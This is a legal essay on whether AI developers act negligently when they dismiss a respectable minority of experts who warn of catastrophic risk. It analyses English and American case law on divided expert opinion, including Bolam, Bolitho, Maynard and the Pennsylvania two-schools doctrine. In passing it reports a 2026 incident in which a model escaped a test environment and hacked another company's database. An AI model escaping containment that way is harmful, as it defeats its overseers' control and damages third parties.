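# When a Respectable Minority of Experts Should Constrain AI Developers' Risk Decisions

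## The legal question raised by divided expert opinion

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care where the law requires it. It is part of tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries apply it to surgeons, drivers and engineers, and have often had to judge people who acted while experts in their field disagreed.

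Some researchers warn that the most capable general-purpose AI models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death, human extinction or loss of human control over AI systems. Others think the danger is remote. The legal question is whether a company that trains and releases these models (a "developer") acts reasonably when it sets aside the warning of a credible minority.

Negligence is the place to look for an answer because it is the law most likely to apply. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing American law. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it took every care, might also apply if courts treated AI models as products, but most states have not settled whether software is a product. For England, the UK Jurisdiction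 Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, sets out the existing law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *AI liability* (2026), the taskforce expects contracts to allocate most liability and negligence to fill the gaps. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer, so their claims would probably depend on negligence.

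### The elements of negligence

A claimant has to establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote.

A *duty of care* is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a given person or class of people. In American law the duty is broad. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes it to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk. English law is less generous to claimants. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. It considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible for creating a source of danger if it builds a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what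 harm misuse could do, but it expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far wider damage than a knife, but adds that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty owed to an indeterminate class of people. An English claim might therefore fail before the court heard any expert evidence on the size of the risk.

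*Breach* means falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the law demands. The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, so a defendant can be in breach even if it sincerely believed it was being careful.

*Causation* usually depends on whether the damage would have happened but for the breach. *Remoteness* then excludes liability for kinds of damage that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

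The medical case *Khan v Meadows* (2021) illustrates the separate roles of these elements. Dr Khan had given Ms Meadows mistaken advice about the risk of having a child with haemophilia, and Ms Meadows's son was born with both haemophilia and autism. According to its summary of the decision, the UK Supreme Court found a duty, a breach and a causal link between the mistake and the birth. But Dr Khan was liable only for the costs of the haemophilia, because her duty did not extend to unrelated risks, such as autism, that might arise in any pregnancy. To account for this limit, the court recast the four elements as six questions. One question, in the UKSC Blog's wording, is which "risks of harm to the claimant" the law obliges the defendant to guard against. A claimant suing a developer would likewise have to tie the developer's carelessness to a risk that the law required it to guard against,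 rather than show carelessness in general.

Disagreement among experts bears mainly on breach and foreseeability. What precautions are reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm looked beforehand, and in a technical field the court learns that largely from experts. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it at the time. Foreseeability helps determine whom the duty protects, what care it demands and which losses are too remote. Experts may also disagree about causation after an accident, but whether a particular model was responsible is a separate question from how probable an accident was before release.

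The court has to judge the developer's decision by what the state of expert opinion required when the decision was made. By the time of a trial, the accident has happened, and the people who warned of it will seem to have been right. But the accident does not prove that the developer was careless, because very unlikely events sometimes happen.

How much a warning contributes to foreseeability is unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from many AI experts, together with the companies' own acknowledgements, will tend to lead courts to see serious misuse of AI models as foreseeable. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and note that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. The answer depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, discusses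 the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that failures of alignment, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, are foreseeable as a class even if no one could predict the particular instance. The paper accepts that this argument helps to establish a duty, but not that it shows how to divide fault among several parties.

### Two uses of a minority opinion

In a negligence case, a minority expert opinion can excuse a defendant who followed it or count against one who ignored it.

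Suppose that most surgeons treat a condition by operating early, but a minority prefer to wait. A surgeon waits, and the patient is harmed and sues. The surgeon calls members of the minority as witnesses, and their support may be a complete defense. Now suppose that the surgeon instead operates early, as most do, after the minority had warned that early operations are dangerous. The patient is harmed and sues, and calls members of the minority as witnesses against the surgeon.

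The best-known rules on divided expert opinion concern professional negligence, such as a claim against a surgeon for waiting to operate. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice as proper, according to *The evolving standard*, Legal Futures' guide to professional negligence and AI. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis by the court. American malpractice law similarly protects doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that *Bolam* still applies in clinical negligence claims about AI. The defendant in those claims, however, is the clinician or hospital that uses the technology, not the company that trained the model.

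A developer that dismisses a minority's warning is in the same position as the surgeon who operated early. If *Bolam* applied without qualification, the developer would usually win, because it could point to a responsible body of opinion, in fact the majority, that supported its decision.

The respectable minority rule cannot simply be reversed so that a minority's objection establishes liability. If a respectable minority's support always excused a practitioner and such a minority's objection always made one liable, practitioners on either side of a divided profession would be both protected and liable. A minority's credibility therefore cannot constrain a defendant without some further factor. Candidates include weak reasoning by the majority, the size of the possible harm, the low burden of a precaution, and the fact that the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

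The disputes also differ in subject. Witnesses in a *Bolam* case testify about whether a practice is proper, whereas much of the disagreement about catastrophic AI risk is over how likely a disaster is. Believing that a disaster is improbable is not the same as endorsing a particular decision to release a model, so a developer that cites experts who hold this belief must still show why their estimate makes its own conduct reasonable.

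No known judgment applies *Bolam* or *Bolitho* to a developer's dismissal of catastrophic risk. American courts have begun to hear tort suits about general-purpose models, but the prominent ones Ramakrishnan collects concern injuries to individuals, such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. One of the earliest, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025 and then settled. Any claim about what *Bolam* and *Bolitho* imply for catastrophic risk is therefore an argument by analogy.

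### The decisions at issue

Four kinds of decision could come under scrutiny.

Training a stronger model can create danger before any customer has access to it. A developer first trains a model on enormous quantities of data and then extends its abilities, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers prompting a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escaping and damaging millions of machines. Something similar has since happened. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database. Developers also use their strongest models inside the firm, often for AI research itself, and a rule that covered only commercial release would miss the risks of this internal use.

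A developer can release a model by keeping it on its own servers and selling access, by giving different users different levels of access, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publishing the weights is irreversible. A developer that keeps control can still correct a flaw or cut off a dangerous user, so it has some chance to act on a warning that proves right after release.

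The safeguards a developer can choose include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for suspicious use and checking who the user is. Ramakrishnan describes such measures as decidedly imperfect but substantial where the developer retains control. If the developer has published the model's weights, a user with modest technical skill can remove the built-in refusals.

A developer can delay a release while it tests further or while others prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because it could carry out cyberattacks, giving access to certain parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before a broader release. This is evidence that delay is practical for at least one leading company, but not that the law would ever have required it.

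A warning's implications depend on which decision it concerns. Better safeguards may largely address a minority's fear that criminals will misuse a model. But if the minority fears that a sufficiently capable model will escape human control during development, safeguards added at release come too late, and the warning concerns whether to train the model at all.

### Reasonable care outside the courtroom

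The great majority of viable tort claims settle, and those that reach judgment can take years or decades. The standard of care therefore has most of its influence when people try to work out in advance what it requires.

A company board that has to approve a release, for example, must decide how much testing is enough, and it will want to be able to defend that decision later. The duties that van der Merwe and colleagues suggest exploring include one to deliberate adequately about risk before major decisions on developing, storing or releasing a powerful model. Under such a duty, the board's handling of dissenting experts would matter as well as its final decision. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point to a selection effect, in which the companies keenest to release may be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. An external standard provides some check on this because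 the developer does not get to decide which experts to believe.

Insurers also have a direct interest. An insurer that covers negligence claims has to estimate when a court would find its customer careless, and it can charge more if the customer's precautions are poor, but it has to know what those precautions are. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not transparent enough about their safety measures, testing and governance, which makes their safety claims hard to verify. Insurance may also have limited reach over catastrophic AI risk, because insurers may be unable to price losses so large and uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, restates a proposal for strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A court applying that rule would not need to ask whether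 the developer's care was reasonable, so expert disagreement would matter mainly to the price of insurance.

Legislators also borrow the idea of due care. The findings in California's frontier AI statute of 2025 state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would impose on developers a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. With wording like this, someone must still decide which risks are foreseeable when experts disagree. Statutes also influence negligence cases. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but compliance does not ordinarily guarantee that a developer has done enough.

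### An invented example

The following case is invented. Its figures describe no real company, model or survey.

A developer has finished training a new model. It can release the model now or spend $500 million on delay and further testing. The model might cause an accident that would kill a million people, and the delay and testing would cut that risk by a tenth, whatever its size.

Of the 100 qualified experts on the subject, 80 put the chance of the accident at 1 in 100,000 and 20 put it at 1 in 100. The developer knows of both estimates, relies on the 80, and releases the model now.

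The example is much simpler than any real dispute. All 100 experts agree on what the accident would be and what testing would achieve, and they disagree only about how likely the accident is. Real experts disagree about all three, and many decline to give a number. The example also leaves open why the 20 are so much more worried than the 80, and whether the 80 have examined the 20's reasons.

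## How expert support protects a defendant

If someone sued the developer in the invented example, its lawyers would probably call as witnesses some of the 80 experts who thought an accident very unlikely. Doctors sued for malpractice do much the same, and courts have worked out in some detail how far such witnesses protect them. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, which was tried before a judge and jury in February 1957.

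### The *Bolam* case

John Bolam, who had severe depression, entered Friern Hospital in London as a voluntary patient in 1954. On a consultant's recommendation, he agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass an electric current through the brain to induce a seizure. During his second treatment, the convulsions drove the heads of both thigh bones through the hip sockets and broke his pelvis on both sides. According to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021), a history of the case from a defence organisation for doctors, six other patients at the hospital had suffered fractures from the therapy.

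The doctor had not given Bolam a relaxant drug, which would have weakened the convulsions. Nobody restrained him beyond supporting his chin and holding his shoulders, although nurses stood on either side of the couch in case he fell. Nobody had told him about the risk of a fracture, which *Does doctor know best?* (Shuaib and Shuaib, 2009) puts at 1 in 10,000. Bolam claimed that all three omissions were negligent.

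Doctors disagreed about whether Bolam should have been given relaxant drugs, manually restrained, or warned of the risks. His expert, a distinguished psychiatrist, called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy" and testified that he always warned his own patients. But a firm body of medical opinion opposed relaxants, according to *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)* (Brooke, 2015), a lecture by a former appeal judge. Some doctors thought the drugs could kill. Some competent practitioners also believed that the less they restrained a patient, the lower the risk of a fracture. On warnings, the hospital's witnesses testified that the dangers were minimal, or that fully explaining them might drive a mentally ill patient away from the only treatment likely to help. The doctor who treated Bolam admitted knowing that some colleagues used relaxants, but his own training had taught him otherwise.

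Mr Justice McNair told the jury how to deal with this disagreement. In an ordinary case, he said, the standard is the conduct of the ordinary person, the "man on the top of a Clapham omnibus". Where the work needs special skill, the standard is that of the ordinary competent practitioner of that skill, who need not be the best in the field. Under what is called the professional practice test, a doctor is therefore not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" skilled in the art, even if another body of opinion takes the contrary view.

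The judge also gave the jury what Brooke calls "a very strong steer" on the failure to warn. He suggested that they might well think nobody could criticise a doctor for not stressing dangers he believed to be minimal when he saw the treatment as the patient's only hope of a cure. The jury found for the hospital. English courts no longer apply the Bolam test to the disclosure of risks to patients, but it still governs diagnosis and treatment.

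*Doctor Knows Best?* (1995), a critical article on the test, points out that McNair's direction is ambiguous. It could mean that the court decides what care was reasonable, using professional practice as evidence, or that the profession decides and the court checks only whether the defendant complied. The word "responsible" leaves room for the first reading, but English courts mostly followed the second for several decades. In Brooke's summary, the medical profession, not the judges, in effect set the standards.

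### Why the better argument may not win

Scottish law had reached a similar position two years earlier. In *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), a patient sued after a hypodermic needle broke while a doctor was using it. Lord President Clyde said that diagnosis and treatment leave ample scope for genuine differences of opinion. To establish negligence, the patient had to prove that the doctor had failed in a way that no doctor of ordinary skill would if acting with ordinary care.

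Under Clyde's test, a claimant must show that no ordinarily skilled and careful doctor would have acted as the defendant did. Finding ten excellent doctors who would have acted differently is not enough, and neither is showing that the defendant departed from normal practice. According to *English law for the surgeon II*, a guide to clinical negligence, the claimant must prove that there was a usual and normal practice, that the surgeon did not adopt it, and that no professional of ordinary skill would have taken the same course.

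The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, applied the *Bolam* test strictly in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984). Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but might have Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal without prompt treatment. A sputum test could confirm tuberculosis, but the result would take some weeks. The consultants chose to operate at once to look for Hodgkin's disease. The operation risked damaging a nerve serving the larynx, and this happened even though the surgeon operated competently. The patient argued that the doctors should have waited for the test result.

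The trial judge preferred the patient's expert to those of the defence and found negligence. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding, and the House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal. The case summary *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* quotes Lord Scarman, who accepted that a court may prefer one body of opinion to another but held that this preference is no basis for finding negligence. The claim fails if an equally competent body of opinion supports the medical decision as reasonable. It also made no difference that the operation turned out to be unnecessary.

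The consultants in *Maynard* acted on the less likely diagnosis because it was the more dangerous one. The professional practice test protected them for this caution but did not require it. It would equally have protected them for waiting, provided that a responsible body of opinion supported waiting.

English courts do not require a defendant to have studied the disagreement between experts. In *Ten years on*, a review of the law on medical advice, Mulheron (2026) explains that a doctor need not anticipate the contrary view or conduct a cost-benefit analysis of the competing opinions. She cites *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council*, in which a majority of the Court of Appeal thought that such a requirement "would drastically alter the law of negligence". The court may reject the defence experts' opinion only if it fails the logical-basis test from *Bolitho*, not merely because the other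 side's experts are more persuasive.

As Mulheron describes the law, the protection under *Bolam* depends on whether responsible practitioners support what the defendant did, even if the defendant never considered why others objected. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use *Bolam* against a developer that ignored a warning.

### How large the supporting group must be

Neither McNair nor Clyde said how many experts a defendant needs. *De Freitas v O'Brien*, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1995, was the English case that tested the lower limit. The patient had intractable pain after a spinal operation. Her surgeon suspected that something was pressing on a nerve root and operated again to find out, although there were no clear clinical signs of this and the imaging did not show it. Her experts thought the second operation was unjustified. The surgeon's experts, who specialised in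 the spine, testified that it was reasonable and necessary.

In *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, the patient objected that the specialists who supported the defendant were a very small and unrepresentative group. The trial judge accepted them as a responsible body, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the patient's appeal. According to Casemine's summary, the court held that a body of opinion is responsible because of its reputation, respectability and expertise, whatever its size. Lawyers usually cite the case for the proposition that 11 spinal surgeons could be enough to form a responsible body.

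The result depended partly on how the court defined the field. According to Medical Law Reports' *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995), one issue on the appeal was whether spinal surgery had become a recognised sub-speciality "which should be judged by its own standards". Eleven surgeons are a tiny fraction of all orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons but a larger share of a small speciality. A court hearing a claim against an AI developer could similarly count all machine learning researchers, only those who study catastrophic risk, or only those who have built the largest models. The same opinion might be marginal in one group and dominant in another. Casemine reports that the court treated the defendant himself as one of the credible specialists. If courts took the same approach to developers, a company's own scientists might count towards the body of opinion that excused it.

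The case also indicates that the defendant's own behaviour may matter little. The trial judge found that the surgeon had falsified his operation notes. The Court of Appeal treated this as serious but not decisive, because responsible specialists supported the decision to operate whether or not the notes were accurate. Dishonesty may damage a defendant's credibility as a witness, but under *Bolam* it does not make an acceptable practice negligent.

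### American versions of the rule

American courts reach a similar result under the "two schools of thought" doctrine, but they disagree about how many supporters a school needs. Courts in Arizona, Florida and Washington have required support from a "respectable minority" of the profession, while Pennsylvania requires a "considerable number".

In *Jones v. Chidester* (Papadakos, 1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided how much expert support a doctor needs for a complete defence to malpractice. Billy Jones had leg surgery in 1979, and the surgeon, John Chidester, used a tourniquet to keep blood out of the way. Jones later developed nerve damage and blamed the tourniquet. Both sides called experts. The trial judge told the jury that Chidester was not liable if a "reputable and respected" body of experts supported his treatment, and the jury found in his favour. The Supreme Court held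 that the instruction was wrong because it mentioned the quality of the supporters but not their number. It reasoned that a "small minority" should not be able to trigger a complete defence. The treatment must have the support of a considerable number of recognised and respected professionals in the defendant's area of expertise. They need not be a majority, and the court declined to set a figure. It sent the case back for a new trial.

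The same court had already rejected the defence in *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital* (1980), where doctors had delayed giving antibiotics to a patient with a suspected tear in the oesophagus. An expert conceded that a "small respected body" of practitioners would have waited, but testified that the great majority would not. Under *De Freitas*, a body like that might have been enough. But 11 spinal surgeons might qualify even in Pennsylvania if the court treated spinal surgery as the relevant area of expertise.

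The burden of proof also differs. In England the claimant must prove breach on the balance of probabilities (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). In Pennsylvania the defendant must prove that there are two schools of thought. If the evidence on this point is evenly balanced, the English claimant loses, but the Pennsylvania defendant loses the defence. Papadakos wrote that the defendant's burden "should not prove burdensome". Once an expert gives factual reasons for believing that a considerable number of professionals agree with the treatment, the question goes to the jury. Justice Zappala agreed with the result in *Jones* but thought that the judge, not the jury, should decide whether two schools exist.

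In *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that expert testimony alone can establish a school of thought. Two surgeons had removed a benign tumour from a nerve in Hiren Gala's neck under local anaesthetic, and he alleged permanent damage to the nerve. There was no medical literature on which kind of anaesthetic to use for this operation. According to the opinions reproduced on FindLaw, one defence expert testified that a considerable number of reputable surgeons removed tumours from that part of the neck under local anaesthetic, and that he had done so himself many times. The plaintiff can point out the lack of literature in cross-examination.

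The court did require some factual basis. It distinguished an earlier dental case, *Tesauro v. Perrige*, in which an oral surgeon had injected alcohol near a patient's damaged socket. His experts relied on old textbooks, and neither had used the technique on such a patient. Their testimony was not enough to show that a considerable number of practitioners accepted the technique.

Justice Nigro, dissenting in *Gala*, would have required a defendant to produce literature that was available at the time and that he had consulted. In his view, a school of thought is more than a "spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". The majority had good reasons to reject this rule for surgery, where much knowledge passes by word of mouth. But in a dispute over an AI model, the rule would have the advantage of preventing a company from releasing the model first and finding experts to defend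 the decision only after an accident.

The Pennsylvania doctrine may also not cover disagreements over diagnosis, a limit that may matter more for AI. In *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* (1989), a doctor diagnosed a two-year-old boy with an upper respiratory infection, but the boy died and the autopsy showed pneumonia. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* (1993), a law journal's note on *Jones*, reports that an intermediate appeal court held the two-schools instruction was a mistake because the experts disagreed about the diagnosis, not about how to treat a known illness. Disagreement over how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like a dispute over diagnosis than a choice between accepted treatments, so a developer in a state that drew this distinction might not get the defence. The distinction would not defeat the defence in English law, because *Maynard* covers diagnosis as well as treatment.

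### The reasons for deference

The usual justification for these rules is that judges and jurors lack the expertise to choose between rival specialists. Justice McDermott argued in *Jones* that doctors themselves disagree about whether to operate or wait, or from which direction to approach the site of an illness, and that a layperson cannot answer these questions. Mulheron similarly confines the *Bolam* test to matters of clinical judgment, where the court lacks the necessary skill.

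This argument seems to apply equally to engineers and architects, whose expertise judges also lack, yet Shuaib and Shuaib note that courts have readily questioned the standard practices of both. Judges' lack of expertise is a good reason to hear experts, but not necessarily to let one group of them decide the case. *Doctor Knows Best?* adds that deference is hardest to defend when the question lies partly or wholly outside the profession's competence. Machine-learning researchers have expertise on technical questions, such as how often a certain kind of model deceives its users, but they have no special authority to decide whether a company may expose strangers to a small chance of death in order to release a product sooner.

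The testimony may also not reflect what the profession thinks. Brooke recalls that in the 1960s many doctors felt it "wasn't really cricket" to testify against another doctor. If most people with the relevant technical knowledge worked for AI developers, a court would have reason to worry that they would be similarly reluctant to testify against a developer.

A second justification for protecting minority practices is that a profession needs room to innovate. If the law accepted only the majority's practice, a doctor who tried something better would risk liability whenever a patient came to harm.

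But the rule protects old methods just as readily. Berz observes that if custom alone defines the standard of care, innovators remain open to liability while those who follow custom can defeat every claim. *Bolam* protected an older practice, electroconvulsive therapy without anaesthetic or relaxants, which according to MDDUS was already falling out of favour in the 1950s. A true pioneer, on the other hand, may have no body of experts to call in support. The need for innovation is therefore a better reason to tolerate reasonable experiments than to grant immunity for whatever a group of respected practitioners does.

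A third reason is that hindsight can distort how a court judges a decision, and evidence of what competent people thought at the time helps to correct this. In *Maynard*, Lord Scarman guarded against hindsight by asking whether a responsible body of opinion would have accepted the decision when the doctors made it.

This reason is much weaker when someone warned of the danger in advance, such as in a memorandum written before a model's release, because the court is then not inventing the danger after the event. The court still has to avoid giving the memorandum too much weight just because its prediction came true, and it should consider how many other alarming predictions did not. But it can do this by examining the evidence available at the time, without having to accept the opinion of whichever experts support the defendant. Experts who testify after an accident can also be biased by hindsight,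 or by a wish to defend decisions like their own.

Despite these objections, deference can still be justified in ordinary medical cases. A surgeon often has to choose quickly between two respectable techniques and should not be liable for choosing either. The case for deference is considerably weaker when the defendant had months to investigate a warning and much of the dispute is about how much danger other people should have to bear.

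### What follows for a developer

If the professional practice test were the whole law and applied to developers, the argument for a developer's immunity would run as follows:

1. A defendant is not negligent if a responsible body of opinion accepts its conduct as proper (*Bolam*).
2. A small number of reputable specialists can form a responsible body (*De Freitas*).
3. It makes no difference that another body of opinion condemns the conduct, or that the judge finds that body more persuasive (*Bolam* and *Maynard*).
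4. The defendant need not have weighed the opposing view (*Adams*).
5. Some responsible experts accept the developer's decision to release its model as proper.

The developer is therefore not negligent, whatever the other experts believe. This argument does not depend on which side is larger, so the developer could ignore a majority as safely as a minority.

Several premises behind this conclusion are open to dispute. *Bolitho* qualifies the first, and Pennsylvania courts reject the second. The test also may not apply to developers at all, since courts created it for skilled professions and have not decided whether building AI models is one.

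The fifth premise is easy to grant too quickly, because an expert who thinks the risk is low may not endorse the release. In the invented example, an expert could share the majority's estimate and still think the company should pay for the delay and testing, given what is at stake. The developer would have to ask its witnesses whether it was proper to release the model without the extra testing, and some of the 80 might say no.

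Suppose, however, that all 80 say yes. Under *Bolam* alone the developer wins, and the warning from the other 20 does not affect the result. The developer knew of that warning and did not ask about the reasons for it, but the doctor in *Bolam* also knew that some of his colleagues used relaxants. Under *Hunter v Hanley* the injured people would have to show that no developer of ordinary skill, acting with ordinary care, would have released the model. Evidence that a careful competitor would have released it could defeat the claim.

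If the numbers were reversed, with 80 experts putting the chance at 1 in 100 and 20 putting it at 1 in 100,000, the developer would still win in England, provided that the 20 were reputable specialists who accepted the release as proper. It could probably raise the defence in Pennsylvania too, if the doctrine covered this kind of dispute, because a considerable number need not be a majority. With only two supporters, the defence would very likely fail in Pennsylvania, and an English court would have to decide whether two people can be a body of opinion.

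If the extra testing cost $500 instead of $500 million, or the accident would kill a hundred million people instead of one million, the professional practice test would produce the same result as long as the supporting experts held to their opinion. The size of the harm and the cost of preventing it affect the result only through those experts' opinions. This is often tolerable in surgery because the experts are used to weighing risks and benefits to the same patient. Experts on AI have no comparable experience of weighing a company's costs against a million deaths.

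### Whether jurors may adopt the minority's standard

The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Standard of Care* (1993), part of an American legal guide for physicians, states that jurors may decide that the minority's standard is the proper one and that a physician who followed the majority was negligent. If that were settled law, a warning from a minority like the 20 experts in the original example could constrain a defendant even when most of the profession supported the defendant.

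The authority for this proposition is weak. The guide cites no case for it, and the publisher marks the text as not updated. The Pennsylvania decisions weigh against it. In *Remley v. Plummer* (1922), the origin of that state's doctrine, the court held that a jury may not decide which of two recognised systems of surgery is best, and that the defendants were not negligent for adopting the majority's view. *Levine v. Rosen* (1992) shows how this works when one group recommends a stricter precaution. The American Cancer Society recommended a mammogram every year for women over fifty, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended only that they have one "regularly". The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a considerable number of respected physicians followed each recommendation, so the stricter one did not set the standard for everyone. In England, the trial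 judge in *Maynard* did roughly what the guide allows jurors to do, and the higher courts reversed him.

The guide's claim is more plausible where the two-schools doctrine does not apply, because jurors who hear conflicting experts may then believe the plaintiff's experts even if they are in a minority. After *D'Angelis*, this could happen in Pennsylvania when the experts disagree about a diagnosis, and perhaps, by analogy, when they disagree about how dangerous an AI model was. But the jury would not have to accept the minority's opinion, and the developer could not predict which side it would believe.

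There is firmer authority that following majority practice may not protect a defendant. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held an ophthalmologist negligent as a matter of law for failing to give a patient an eye pressure test that could have prevented glaucoma, even though he had met his profession's standard. The court decided for itself that the standard was too low, rather than adopting the view of a dissenting school of ophthalmologists. *Panacea or Pandora's Box* cites the case as an exception to the usual deference to professional standards.

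## When a court rejects the experts who support a defendant

In *Helling*, the court set its own standard, higher than the profession's. English judges have a narrower power. They can hold that the expert opinion supporting a defendant has no logical basis. That opinion then does not count as responsible, and the defendant loses the protection of *Bolam*. The House of Lords explained this power in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), although the defendant in that case won.

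### The *Bolitho* case

In January 1984 two-year-old Patrick Bolitho's parents brought him back to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London with croup, an illness that narrows a child's airway (Spencer, 1998, *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*). At about 12.40 pm on 17 January, he turned white and his breathing alarmed an experienced ward sister. She called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn, who said she would come but did not. Patrick recovered, but the same thing happened at 2 pm. Dr Horn was busy in a clinic and said she had asked a junior doctor to go, but the batteries in the junior doctor's pager were flat. Patrick recovered again. Half an hour later he stopped breathing and his heart stopped. Staff revived him after nine or ten minutes, but he had catastrophic brain damage and later died.

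The health authority admitted that Dr Horn should have come or sent someone, but denied that her absence had caused the damage. Both sides agreed that intubation (putting a tube into the windpipe) before the third episode would have prevented the cardiac arrest. But Dr Horn testified that she would not have intubated Patrick even if she had come, and the trial judge believed her. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (Fordham, 1998) explains that the family could still win if failing to intubate would itself have been contrary to accepted practice. This is because a doctor cannot escape liability for one negligent act by saying that she would have committed another.

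Five medical experts testified for the family that any competent doctor would have intubated, at least after the second episode, because Patrick was heading for respiratory failure. Three testified for the health authority that the symptoms the nurses described did not fit a progressive decline, so intubation would have been inappropriate. The trial judge was most impressed by one of the three, Dr Dinwiddie, a specialist in children's respiratory diseases at Great Ormond Street. The judge admitted that the family's argument appealed to him "as a layman", since intubation looked like the safe option after two frightening episodes. But he thought that accepting it would mean substituting his own views for those of the medical experts, and he found for the health authority.

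The House of Lords upheld his decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the only reasoned judgment, held that Dr Dinwiddie's opinion withstood logical analysis. To intubate a small child, doctors must anaesthetise and ventilate him, which carries a risk of injury and death. Dr Dinwiddie thought total respiratory collapse was unlikely, and it was not illogical to prefer that small risk to the risks of the procedure.

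In *Case analysis*, Jones (2002), an anaesthetist and barrister, found the result medically illogical. Jones thought the court should have asked whether the hospital had a safe system of care for a child whose airway might suddenly close, rather than what one absent doctor would have done.

### The logical-basis test

Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a doctor does not escape liability just because several experts genuinely believe the treatment was sound. The experts must show that their opinion has a logical basis. *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* (Mr Justice Stewart, 2019) quotes a further requirement he set for decisions that involve weighing risks against benefits. The judge must be satisfied that the experts compared the two and "reached a defensible conclusion".

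An expert who testifies only that they would have done the same has therefore not said enough. But the duty to compare risks and benefits falls on the experts who later give evidence. Lord Browne-Wilkinson did not say that the defendant must have made the comparison before acting.

According to the extracts in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, he also thought it would "very seldom" be right for a judge to find a competent expert's opinion unreasonable, and that a judge could do so only if the opinion "cannot be logically supported at all". That phrase makes an opinion harder to reject than the requirement to compare risks and benefits does. An expert who never considered an obvious danger would fail that requirement, even if a cleverer witness could have made a logical case for the same conclusion.

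Later judges have given more guidance on how to test an expert's opinion. Stewart relies on Mr Justice Green's list of considerations in *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust*. An expert's good faith is necessary but not sufficient. Competence and respectability matter, but a highly respected expert may still reach a conclusion that the court does not accept as logical. The most important consideration by far is the logic of the opinion, which the judge should test for internal consistency and against the rest of the evidence. Green also warned that experts often base their reports on factual assumptions and then fail to revisit them when the evidence at trial turns out differently.

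Fordham, writing soon after *Bolitho*, predicted that claimants would almost never succeed. In most trials a judge only has to find one side's witnesses more convincing, but here the judge has to condemn the other side's as irresponsible and illogical. Her prediction was too pessimistic, though it is still usually hard for claimants to succeed. *Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) surveys the case law and gives fourteen examples of decisions in which the court found that the experts had compared risks and benefits and that there was no breach, and six in which the court rejected the reasoning offered in the defendant's support. These examples are not a full count, but they show that courts do sometimes use this power.

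### Recurring grounds for rejection

In several of these cases, the supporting experts could not give a good reason why the defendant had not taken an easy precaution. The classic example is *Hucks v Cole*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1968. According to the headnote in *Hucks v Cole* (1993), a patient on a maternity ward had a septic spot, and her doctor prescribed the antibiotic tetracycline. Her septic spots had not healed by the end of the course. The doctor knew that they contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but he did not give her penicillin, and she developed severe blood poisoning. A number of distinguished doctors testified that they would not have given penicillin either.

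The court nevertheless found the doctor negligent. Lord Justice Sachs said that when professionals knowingly take "risks of grave danger", a court must anxiously examine their reasons "however small the risk", particularly if they could avoid it easily and cheaply. Fordham points out that the claim in *Hucks* was stronger than the one in *Bolitho* because penicillin was a simple treatment and the doctor faced no emergency.

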